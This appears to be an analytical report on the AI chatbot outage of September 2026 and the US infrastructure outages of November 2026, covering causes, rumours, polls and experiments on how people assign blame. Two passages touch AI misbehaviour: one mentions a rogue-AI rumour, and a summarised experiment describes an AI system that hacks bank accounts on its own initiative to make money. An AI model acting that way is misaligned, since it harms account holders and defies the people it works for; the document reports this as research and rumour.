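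Other people suspected Cloudflare because its identifiers appeared in ChatGPT's error pages. This was worth checking, since a Cloudflare failure had stopped both ChatGPT and Claude in November 2025. But Cloudflare normally carries ChatGPT's traffic, so its identifiers can appear on an error page whatever the cause. CircleID reported that none of Cloudflare, Amazon or Microsoft had announced a major failure at the time.

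A contributor to Privacy Forum, an email newsletter, wrote of "a strong suspicion inside the technical community" that shared computing was involved. The contributor compared the AI companies to a cartel because they rent capacity from one another in ways outsiders can't see, but admitted that the details might never come out. The complaint about secrecy is reasonable, but secrecy is not evidence that a hidden connection caused this outage.

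The AI Downside similarly went beyond the evidence when its introduction stated that the outage "exposed how much shared plumbing" the chatbots have. The article conceded that nobody had proved a single cause. It also complained that none of the companies had given a clear explanation. That criticism was fair to Anthropic but less fair to the other two, since OpenAI had named a routing error and SpaceXAI had named Memphis the day before.

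### People whose fallback was another chatbot

Users learned of the outage one service at a time. Duke IT's *AI* (2026), a series of notices from Duke University in North Carolina, first warned staff and students about ChatGPT at 15:11 UTC and said the problem was not specific to the university. The department added Claude 18 minutes later, about two hours after Claude's errors had begun. Anyone who switched to Claude after the first notice could easily have run into a second failure without warning.

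Within an hour of ChatGPT's failure, Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages were common but rarely hit all three services at once. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* warned its readers, who manage companies' computer systems, that paying several AI providers might not keep their work going.

Individuals could switch providers more easily than companies could. Someone who wanted help with an email could open Gemini within a minute, if they knew it was working. Many companies, however, have software that sends requests to a particular model, such as Claude. Ticong pointed out that this software moves to another provider automatically only if engineers have set this up beforehand, and that coding tools may stay unavailable until someone redirects them. Employees may also need new permissions, or have to rewrite their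 instructions for a different model.

After service returned, some Codex users still had to reconnect their phones to the tool. Notebookcheck suggested keeping a small AI model on one's own computer. The model would be less capable but would work offline. Reporters wrote much more about how companies could suffer than about any particular company's losses, so the cost of the morning's outages is unknown.

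### How much a second provider helps

A backup is much less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the main service. Suppose two services are each down 1 per cent of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 0.01 per cent of the year, or about 53 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops both. Let *p* be the fraction of time each service is down, and β the fraction of that downtime with a shared cause. The fraction of time when both are down is then approximately:

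$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause takes both providers down for 0.001 of the year, or 8.8 hours. Their remaining failures overlap by chance for 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the year, or about 43 minutes. The total is about 9.5 hours, nearly 11 times as long as with independent failures. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real pair of providers.

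| Services a customer can use | Nothing working, if failures are independent | Nothing working, if a tenth of downtime is common to all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 87.6 hours a year | 87.6 hours a year |
| Two | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| Three | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |

A second provider is still worth having in this example because it removes almost 90 per cent of the downtime. A third adds very little if it shares the same weakness. A customer in that position would gain more from one backup on different infrastructure than from several on the same infrastructure.

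On 4 September OpenAI reported 99.64 per cent availability for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4 per cent for Claude's website. If the two failed independently at those rates, both would be down at once for about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes, about three years' worth at that rate. One morning cannot prove that their failures are linked, because independent failures could also produce one long overlap every few years.

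Customers have no good way to estimate β. Providers don't routinely publish which data centre or network each product uses, and the arrangements can change within months, as Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX did. A company that added Grok as a backup for Claude in early 2026 could have found both services relying on the same supplier that May, without having changed anything in its own systems.

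## The US outages of November 2026 and the suspicion of attack

Most people could wait a morning for the chatbots that failed on 3 September 2026. Ten weeks later, Americans had trouble with email, flights, bank accounts and phone payments, all within about a week. Officials quickly said there was no sign of an attack, but many people did not believe them. A second argument began over whether AI was to blame.

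### What failed

The list below draws mainly on *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) and *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date | What failed | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams | Users lost email, meetings and shared files for about 24 hours |
| 13 November | The communications network for US air traffic control | Authorities halted flights nationwide for more than four hours |
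| By 18 November | Apple's App Store and Apple Pay | Both services went down |
| By 18 November | A computer system at United Airlines | The airline delayed and cancelled flights |
| Week of 16 November | Systems at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | Transactions failed, and some customers struggled to get into their accounts |
| Week of 16 November | An internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence | Staff lost an in-house system for classified communications |

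Tangermann does not say how long the failures at Apple and United lasted, and does not report an explanation from either company. Microsoft and the aviation authorities have explained their own outages in detail.

### Microsoft's dormant defect

In its report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. The defect made the servers stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers available, Microsoft had moved traffic from Teams onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The company said the gateways would normally have coped with these conditions. When some gateways stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic, which would have put more load on the rest.

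The defect had been present since an update in July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage reached 74 countries. Most users were probably without Microsoft's services for less time than the "days" Tangermann describes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of the final report, dates the outage to 12 and 13 November. Microsoft announced on Saturday 14 November that everything was working again.

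Microsoft explained the outage in stages. On the Saturday it mentioned a problem from an earlier upgrade to network capacity. By the Monday an executive had set out three main causes in a social media post, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). The written report followed that Friday. Each version added detail without contradicting the last. Microsoft had written the software and was running it, so it had no supplier to blame. The defect existed only in the configuration Microsoft used for its email service, so customers could not have found it on their own Windows machines.

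### How one router stopped the country's flights

At about 4.30 pm Eastern time on Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, told pilots that "all airports are ground stopped". TechRadar's *FAA grounds all US flights due to 'telecommunication outage'* reported that control centres across the country were having trouble communicating with aircraft. Sullivan's Associated Press report, *Could everything be broken?* (2026), said that controllers also had intermittent gaps in their radar coverage. The nationwide ground stop was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

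The next day Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, said that early findings pointed to the contractor L3Harris, which had been updating old equipment at a remote site (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). More details came on 1 December, when Bryan Bedford, the FAA chief, told a House of Representatives panel that a new router had been installed at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on a fibre-optic line that already had a problem. He said the bad installation set off a flood of messages that spread through the FAA's network and overwhelmed it (Inquisitr, 2026, *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop*). Chappell (2026) adds in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* that the contractor had been trying to solve a network problem at the time.

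L3Harris blamed incompatible routers, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). That explanation and the account of a bad installation could both be true. A bad installation would be the fault of the people who did the work, but if the routers were incompatible, whoever chose them and approved the combination would also share the blame.

On 2 December, Duffy blamed L3Harris for the halt, and his department asked its inspector general to investigate the company, ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported. But he also told Congress that the department needed to watch its contractors more closely, according to AP's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). That concession was necessary because L3Harris's mistake explains why one site failed, but not why the failure spread to the whole country.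 Bedford told the House panel that the spread had surprised him, which suggests that the FAA did not know how fragile its network was.

On the day of the halt, Duffy appealed for tens of billions of dollars to modernise air traffic control, and officials explaining the outage emphasised how old the equipment was. Congress had approved $12.5 billion the year before, and the White House wanted $30 billion more. By December Bedford was backing a $50 billion overhaul, while lawmakers pointed out that the $12.5 billion had not been spent. The outage supports the case for a sturdier network, but since it began with the installation of a new device, it supports the case for doing the replacement work more carefully just as well.

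### The chlorine accident in Brühl

On 13 November an automatic dosing system pumped too much chlorine into a pool at Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl, near Cologne. Fifteen guests were hurt and four went to hospital. Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, called the injuries a "direct result" of the Microsoft outage.

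The injuries are well attested, since the figures come from the local fire department. According to EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026), the hotel's operator said that the pool's safety system emailed a warning that never arrived. Sharma (2026), in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage*, traces the report to the German broadcaster WDR. The outage did not cause the chlorine fault, because Microsoft's software did not control the dosing system, as Wilkins acknowledges.

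The timing makes this plausible, because Microsoft's email was still failing for some customers on 13 November. But the operator has an obvious interest in blaming Microsoft. The outage probably removed a warning, though that warning might not have kept guests out of the water, since somebody would have had to read the email and act in time. Whoever set up the system also chose poorly in relying on email for an urgent chemical alarm, because an email can go unread for hours on an ordinary day.

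### Rogue AI, AI-assisted attacks and hurried repairs

People who said that AI had caused the outages meant quite different things. A Fortune headline on 17 November suggested that the White House was beginning to concede that "rogue AI" was attacking people's bank accounts and airline bookings. None of the explanations from officials and companies involved a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

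Others suspected that hackers had used AI to attack the banks and the airlines. The suspicion was reasonable because real attacks were happening at the same time, including malware on hundreds of well-known websites. But officials found no sign that an attack had caused the outages, and no operator reported one.

The third explanation is that some hurried patches (changes to software that fix flaws) broke the systems they were meant to protect. AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. Tangermann cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos had found more than ten thousand of them. Attackers can exploit a flaw once it is known, so companies rush to install patches.

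The story began with the Washington Sun, which cited three unnamed people familiar with private conversations in Congress as saying that bank executives and NSA officials had told lawmakers about the patching. One congressional official said that organisations were trying to install many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". Other publications then repeated the claim, often more confidently, though most relied on the same three people. Ibbetson (2026), in *Inside the secret briefings*, attributed the whole wave of outages to patching, and Tangermann's headline presented this explanation as an admission by the banks and the NSA. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, quoted the remark that "complex systems fail in boring ways" and wrote more cautiously that the banks and the NSA had "reportedly" made the connection.

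A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA failure and to the "banking outages", but did not mention the flights. This was some support from an identifiable office, though Warner's staff may have heard the claim in the same private conversations.

Crosscheck, a little-known fact-checking site, rated the claim misleading on 18 November in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) because it conflicted with official statements from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. The site also found it unproven that officials had been more candid in private than in public. A bank or spy agency may not want to admit that it broke its own systems, so official statements are not neutral evidence. But they are on the record, unlike the Sun's sources.

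Six days later Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, went on the record. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported that he blamed the recent glitches at banks on patching in response to AI and said that customers' money was safe. In October his bank had disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws exposed by Mythos. The explanation flatters the bank, because an outage caused by diligent security work sounds better than one caused by neglect, but it also amounts to an admission that the bank caused the trouble itself.

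The evidence for hurried patching is therefore good for Bank of America, fair for the other banks and disputed for the NSA. There is no such evidence for the two largest outages, at Microsoft and the FAA. Microsoft's defect dated from July and appeared under heavy load, and the FAA's outage began with a router installation. Patching could have contributed indirectly to Microsoft's outage, because planned maintenance had reduced its capacity and maintenance can include installing patches, but nothing Microsoft has published suggests this.

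### Why a repair can stop a bank

Patching can cause an outage in two ways, which people who discussed the November failures often failed to distinguish. First, installing a patch commonly means restarting machines or taking them out of service, so a large batch of patches can leave too few machines running. The congressional official seems to have had this in mind. Second, a single patch can change something that an older program depends on, and the program stops working. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, described this second problem to Forlini. He said that an AI system can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else the repair will break, and that the person who approves the repair sees a recommendation and "not the systems it touches".

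A bank that installs too much at once can spread the work over more nights, while one that keeps breaking old programs needs to test each change against those programs first. Both remedies take time. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff could not always test every update fully, because there were so many and attackers might exploit the known flaws in the meantime. CrowdStrike had faced a similar choice in 2024, when it sent its faulty file to every customer at once to protect them quickly.

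Steinhauer compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. The comparison fits the choice between repair and neglect. However, a highway department can announce a closure and post signs for a detour, while the banks' customers had no warning of the outages.

Experts disagreed about how long this would last. Steinhauer expected the number of newly discovered flaws to peak and then fall as organisations fixed the underlying problems. Political Wire's *How AI Is Driving Mass Tech Outages* (2026) quotes a Politico report in which security experts warned that mass outages would "soon become standard". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also expected the race between attackers and defenders to continue as models improved. The outcome depends on whether each new model finds many flaws that its predecessors missed, which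 would keep delaying the peak Steinhauer expected.

If this explanation holds for several banks, their failures were correlated even if they shared no supplier. Many organisations can learn of flaws from AI models within a short period, and they then face the same deadline for repairs. A second bank account would be a less reliable fallback than usual in such a week, because the customer's other bank may be making repairs at the same time.

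### Calm and distrust at the airports

Sullivan and his Associated Press colleagues interviewed travellers during the flight halt and the morning after. Corbyn Wascher, a teacher who had spent four hours in a plane on the tarmac at Charlotte, North Carolina, said the passengers were friendly and the cabin crew handed out water and snacks. Maxine Gustafson, a physician assistant stranded in Chicago, had booked a rental car to get home to Minneapolis with her colleagues. Caroline Ruiz, who was on her way to Australia, slept beside a heating vent at Newark airport and joked that the Microsoft outage had given her "kind of" a free day on the Thursday.

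The same people were uneasy about the cause. Gustafson said the week's events had left her feeling afraid and helpless, and made her wonder whether there had been a cyberattack. Chuck Amasio, who had spent part of the evening in an airport bar, thought of countries that fight wars by shutting down airspace or a power grid. Tori Perkins, who spent Friday night at San Diego airport, was calm about the delay but did not "necessarily believe what the government says", and was not surprised that Duffy had used the occasion to ask for more money.

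A handful of interviews chosen by journalists can't show how common these views were, but they do show that people can be distrustful and still behave well, as frightened people did in Spain. Perkins' remark also suggests that listeners who already doubted the government could take Duffy's explanation for a sales pitch, even if he was right that the system needed the money.

Sullivan's article also illustrates how unrelated events begin to look like a pattern. It mentions that on the same Friday a tanker hit a cruise ship in New Orleans, drones appeared over an American air base in Britain, and someone found a bomb near an ethanol plant. That afternoon the novelist Stephen King tweeted, as a joke, that aliens had landed and that this was the real reason for the halt. Other people were soon suggesting connections seriously.

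### The blackout that was due on 17 November

The most successful rumour was that the world's internet and banks would shut down on Tuesday 17 November. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026), drawing on fact-checkers at the broadcaster France 24, traces it to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's nationwide test of its emergency alert system, scheduled for 2.20 pm that day.

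Anonymous cryptocurrency accounts presented the test as a threat. One, Whale News Daily, warned that people would wake up to empty bank accounts, and urged them to get cryptocurrency and keep it on an offline device. Short videos in French, Russian and other languages then spread the warning, citing the Microsoft outage as evidence. The story became vaguer on Facebook, where a video with more than 57,000 likes suggested an electromagnetic pulse, a power grid failure or an AI takeover, and described whatever was coming as a planned "reset of technology".

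Unlike the false stories after the Iberian blackout, which explained something that had already happened, this rumour predicted an event on a date that anyone could confirm on a government notice. The deadline gave people a reason to pass the rumour on quickly. It also had an obvious commercial use, since frightened people who followed its advice would buy cryptocurrency. The prediction failed publicly on 18 November, when the internet and the banking system were still there. Wilkins expected believers to choose a new date. The trouble at several American banks that week may have helped them, because it looked like a small part of what the rumour had predicted.

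Political Wire's *Bots Amplified Conspiracy Theories About Tech Outages* (2026) quotes a 19 November Axios report on research that found bots had amplified suspicions of coordinated cyberattacks and government cover-ups. Nobody had established who was behind the bots. Axios concluded that when failures lack a substantive explanation, bot networks will fill the gap "to manufacture panic".

A study of posts cannot establish that conclusion. Amplification makes a claim more visible, but it does not show how many people believed the claim or acted on it. Amasio and Gustafson thought of an attack within hours of the halt, and people have done the same in other outages without bots prompting them, including Cloudflare's own engineers in 2025. Bots may well have made the suspicion look more widespread than it was, but they probably did not create it.

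### What the polls found

For *Tech Troubles*, the pollster Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,050 likely US voters by telephone and online on 18, 19 and 22 November. Of these, 46 per cent thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28 per cent thought they were just a coincidence, and 26 per cent were not sure. The margin of sampling error was three percentage points, so the 18-point gap between the first two groups is far too large to be due to sampling error.

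The choice of answers is a bigger problem, because the three figures add up to 100 per cent and leave no room for any other view. A voter who had read about hurried patching might have believed that the bank outages had a common cause but were not an attack, an opinion that fits neither "coincidence" nor "attack". Some such voters may have chosen "attack" because it was the only answer that connected the events. The 46 per cent is therefore better evidence that people saw a connection than that they were confident an enemy was responsible.

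The figure is nevertheless much higher than in Spain, where 27 per cent of respondents attributed the 2025 blackout to a deliberate act. The two polls used different questions, so the comparison is only rough. But the American outages came in quick succession, and a series of failures looks more deliberate than a single one like Spain's.

YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports a survey conducted for The Economist from 20 to 23 November. Two-thirds of respondents thought major outages had been more frequent than usual lately. Sixty-five per cent were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on computer systems in the United States, including 27 per cent who were very worried. This doesn't confirm Rasmussen's result, because people can worry about future attacks without believing that the recent outages were attacks, but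 it suggests that most Americans were moderately worried.

### "98 percent certainty"

While the planes were still grounded, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that the cause was "not a threat to the US". TechRadar reported that officials saw no indication of an attack but could not yet rule one out. By 17 November, after more outages, Mullin was firmer and said he could tell reporters with "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack".

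Giving a probability had some merit, because officials rarely know everything within days and a flat denial would have done great damage if investigators had later found an intruder. But Mullin did not explain where the number came from, and it sounds more exact than any judgement could have been at that stage. People inclined to suspect an attack could also point to the remaining 2 per cent.

It was unclear, too, what the 98 per cent covered. If it applied to the whole run of outages, the chance of an attack anywhere was 2 per cent. If it applied to each of the six failures separately, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was an attack would be

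$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 per cent. Mullin probably intended no such calculation. The point is only that the same words could describe a remote possibility or one worth investigating, depending on how the listener took them.

His colleagues addressed different questions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the government did not see "the indicia of a coordinated cyber attack", which does not rule out an uncoordinated one. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was "no evidence" of any link between the incidents and no reason to suspect one. Ibbetson quotes both alongside the claim that banks and the NSA had privately told Congress the incidents had a common cause.

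If that claim is right even for the banks, Rubio went too far in denying any link, because incidents can be linked without an attacker. Mullin had come close to offering a common explanation when he said that "new technology" was being put on top of "really old computer systems". That was a reasonable description of the FAA's upgrade, but bank customers learned very little from it. The public thus heard Rubio deny any link and Mullin describe a pattern, while unnamed officials gave the press a third version. It would have been clearer to say that investigators had found no attack, that Microsoft and the FAA had separate faults, and that some other organisations might have broken their systems while repairing them.

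Members of Congress were not satisfied either. On 19 November, *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026) covered a House hearing at which Mullin, Clayton and the deputy director of the FBI were sworn in together. The headline fairly summarized the mood, and Wilkins described a heated debate in Washington over whether the failures were connected. Warner had already said in a statement that AI was moving faster than "our ability to manage its consequences". The statement went beyond the evidence for the flights and for Microsoft, but it offered people a way to connect the outages without assuming an attacker.

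The quality of the explanations also depended on their timing. Microsoft published its report eight days after its outage began. The FAA named the contractor and the upgrade within a day, but Bedford did not explain the router and the flood of messages until 1 December. That was 18 days after the halt and nine days after Rasmussen finished polling voters on what they believed.

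## How blame and communication compare across the cases and in experiments

The table compares the seven cases, with a separate row for each Optus outage. Times run from the start of the failure. An explanation counts as credible if it identified what had broken and later evidence did not overturn it. Cells are empty where there is no reliable information.

| Case | Cause | First official notice | Credible explanation | First target of blame | Responsible in the end | Sanction | Disorder |
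|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty security file | Within hours | Same day in outline, 18 days in full | Microsoft | CrowdStrike; Delta's share is still in dispute | No fine; lawsuits continue | Stranded passengers slept in airports |
| Optus, 2023 | Routing change disconnected routers | Just under 2½ hours | 9 days | Optus | Optus | Penalty of A$12 million; chief executive resigned | |
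| Optus, 2025 | Firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls | Over 14 hours, to officials | About 3 months | Optus | Optus and its contractor Nokia | Court case pending | |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Excess voltage | 3½ hours or less | 7 weeks | Attackers | Still in dispute | First fines in preparation | Queues and rumours; very little crime |
| Cloud failures, 2025 | Separate faults at AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare | | Same day (Cloudflare) | The apps and banks people were using | The cloud companies and, in part, their customers | None | |
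| One chatbot down (ChatGPT, December 2024) | New monitoring software overloaded servers | | | Apple's new link to ChatGPT | OpenAI | None | |
| Three AI providers, September 2026 | Data centre fault (Grok), routing error (ChatGPT), undisclosed (Claude) | Under 20 minutes (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Within a day (Grok and ChatGPT) | Microsoft's cloud | | None | False reports of a common cause |
| US outages, November 2026 | Separate faults, some from hurried repairs | During the flight halt (FAA) | 8 days (Microsoft), 18 days (FAA) | Attackers | Microsoft; L3Harris and, in part, the FAA; Bank of America | None so far | Rumours of a global shutdown; calm travellers |

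People often first blamed a name they already had in mind. In one 2024 outage, that name was on the error screen. In the December 2024 outage, people blamed Apple's new feature, which was in the news. The Optus outage was an exception because customers dealt only with Optus, which was at fault.

Only Optus has paid a regulator's penalty, more because of Australian law than because of how badly it behaved. Australian phone companies must carry emergency calls and check on callers who could not get through, so the regulator could count specific breaches. People harmed by CrowdStrike's file have had to rely on contracts and lawsuits.

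A quick notice did not guarantee a good explanation either, as Anthropic's silence about the cause in September 2026 shows.

The cases differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered. Experiments can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same, but most measure only what people say about an imaginary company.

### Whether people forgive an algorithm

Companies often blame outages on software, as Verizon did in January 2026, and there is some evidence that this helps them. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) tested whether people judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm rather than an employee makes a mistake.

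In a preliminary experiment, 403 adults read about an investment company. Those who read that a financial algorithm had lost customers' money gave the company an average rating of 4.55, compared with 3.63 when a financial manager had lost it. The gap is about 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. When the story included no error, the ratings did not differ significantly, so people were reacting to the algorithm's mistake rather than to algorithms in general.

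The difference also affected how much money people gave. In another experiment, 157 participants could give up to 150 cents of their pay to charity through a retailer that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave about 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Participants in the algorithm group still rated the source of the error 5.8 out of 7 for how human it was, compared with 6.3 in the manager group, presumably because they knew that somebody had chosen to use the algorithm.

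Srinivasan and Abi attribute this to people seeing less of a mind in an algorithm. In a test with 251 people and a story about a car recall, participants thought the algorithm was less able to think and plan than employees, and held it less responsible. The effect on the brand's rating was smaller in this test, at about 0.25 standard deviations.

If that explanation is right, the leniency should shrink as an algorithm seems more human. Four further experiments support this. The figures are average brand ratings, and higher is better.

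| Story, and what made the algorithm seem more human | Participants | Ordinary algorithm | More human algorithm | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses; the algorithm had the name Charles | 372 | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter; the algorithm used machine learning | 310 | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University admissions; it judged personality, not test scores | 400 | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.99 (scores), 4.28 (personality) |
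| Clothing advice; it interacted with the customer | 328 | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.37 (no interaction), 3.48 (interaction) |

The effect reversed in the admissions story, where people judged the university more harshly when an algorithm had misjudged applicants' personalities than when staff had.

A chatbot has most of these features, since it uses machine learning, converses, and may have a human name. An AI provider should therefore expect little leniency when its model gives harmful advice. An outage, such as ChatGPT's in December 2024, is a different kind of error because it doesn't involve a bad answer. None of these experiments shows whether users would see such a failure as the chatbot's mistake, an engineer's mistake, or a breakdown.

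Srinivasan and Abi also tested remedies on 368 people. After an algorithm's error, the brand did better when it promised more technological supervision (4.71) than more human supervision (4.13). After an employee's error, promising more human supervision worked better, though the difference was barely significant. These results concern what reassures people, so a company that followed them blindly could choose the wrong repair. Optus's 2025 outage lasted 14 hours because staff dismissed automatic alerts, so the company needed more human attention whether or not customers found that reassuring.

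### Matching the reply to the crisis

Ma and Zhan found only a weak link between a company's reputation and whether its reply matched the crisis, as Coombs advises. The strength of the link also varied with the group of crises, how researchers measured reputation, the participants and the story they read. This makes it hard to predict how much a matched reply would help a particular company.

Coombs's reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, accepts that the theory has limits and that the results help show when "there are better options". Outages involving several suppliers may well fall outside those limits, because a manager must know what type of crisis the public thinks has occurred to apply the theory. Days after the blackout in Spain, the public was still divided over whether it was an accident or an attack.

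Kim, Avery and Lariscy (2011) reviewed studies of crisis responses published between 1991 and 2009 and found that researchers had concentrated on repairing reputations at the expense of telling people what to do. Coombs himself puts safety instructions first. An experiment that measured only whether readers liked a company would not measure the harm done by a wrong instruction, such as Optus's assurance in 2023 that customers could still call 000.

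The cases offer little evidence that a company's wording determines how it fares after an outage. Free products and the difficulty of switching explain CrowdStrike customers' loyalty at least as well as the company's apologies do. At Optus, the outcry over communication in 2023 led to a chief executive's departure, while the deaths linked to the 2025 outage did not. However, two decisions at one company are too few to show that bad communication threatens an executive's job more than deaths do.

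### Announcing bad news first

Coombs's other main advice is to disclose a problem before somebody else does, a tactic researchers call "stealing thunder". The evidence for it is good in general but weaker for the kind of crisis an outage resembles.

Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink (2018), in *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, gave 180 Dutch participants a story about a brand in trouble, varying whether the brand or a third party revealed the problem and whether it concerned a harmful product or a moral wrong. Disclosure by the brand improved people's attitude, trust and intention to buy overall, but gave no advantage when the problem was a harmful product. If that result holds for services, a company whose servers fail may gain less from disclosing the problem first than one that has, say, concealed a breach of its own rules.

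People can also recognize confessing first as a persuasion tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) reported written answers from 286 Koreans, some of whom were cynical about companies that confess first. It then reported an experiment that varied the timing, the openness of the message and the quality of the company's follow-up. Confessing first worked better than waiting, but it needed good follow-up action.

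A company often hesitates to speak because it doesn't yet know what happened. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) looked for something useful a company could say in the meantime. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a forbidden donation. Some learnt this from an oversight committee and others from the politician, who in some versions also explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the problem. Across this and five similar experiments, either explanation made the person confessing seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert. The explanations helped even when the person did nothing to repair the damage.

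Similarly, in November 2025 Cloudflare described how its engineers had found the fault and admitted that they had first suspected an attack. The experiments concerned individual politicians and doctors, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an AI provider could gain some trust by describing its search for a cause before it has found one.

In most outages, millions of users notice the problem before the company can announce it, so the company can be first to disclose only the cause or the extent. The blocked emergency calls at Optus in September 2025 were an exception. Most customers could not have known about them, so Optus could have told the public first. Instead, it emailed officials an estimate that was far too low. Experiments on early disclosure typically use true disclosures, so they provide little evidence about the effects of badly wrong ones.

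### Blame for failures of AI systems

People will readily blame an AI system itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in Britain and the United States, all using a story in which someone's bank account is hacked. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

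In the first experiment, with 50 participants, a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The effect size was 0.66, which is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied between participants. In the second experiment, with about 160 participants, the user received more blame than the system when the user had ordered the hacking. The average ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the system, with an effect size of 0.96.

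The third experiment swapped the roles: the AI system gave the instruction and a human carried it out. When the system asked only for money and the human decided to hack, people rated the human's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI system that made the same decision in the second experiment. People therefore held a human to a stricter standard than a machine, much as Srinivasan and Abi had found with brands.

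Two further experiments added parties to the story, which makes them more relevant to outages. In one, participants who learnt that the developer had skipped its safety tests blamed the user significantly less, but their view of the AI system hardly changed. In the other, Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans, and blame on a user with an innocent goal fell from 50 to 28.

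Courts cannot assign blame to a machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for accidents involving AI. In the first round, 36 per cent of those who passed a comprehension check assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the AI system was not a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the system.

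One participant's answers show what could happen to the blame. The story concerned a leaked manuscript.

| Division of fault (per cent) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer had absorbed the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If all three had absorbed it in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

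The deployer ended with less fault than it had at the start, while the victim's share more than doubled. Some blame moved to the victim or user in 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had originally blamed the AI, measured against the rule that the deployer should absorb everything. Measured against a proportional split, this happened in 27 per cent of 95 answers. The 27 per cent figure better measures changes of mind, because a proportional split preserves the other parties' relative shares. The 73 per cent figure shows how often victims and users would lose money if the law did not make the deployer responsible for its system.

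Something similar could happen when people attribute an outage to AI, as many did in November 2026. Nobody can fine a model, so people have to blame someone else, and the customer who relied on it is easy to blame. The British minister who told businesses after the AWS outage to take responsibility for their own protection came close to blaming customers.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which Nguyen and colleagues summarise as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. In Elish's comparison, a worker who absorbs the blame for an automated system protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

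Front-line staff fit this description only if they had little control over a failure and still took much of the blame. The 2025 Optus outage comes closest, because the board kept the chief executive while promising to dismiss some staff. But the engineers had some control over the result, while the call-centre workers, who were following a script, had less. Staff also did not take all the blame, since the regulator took the company to court.

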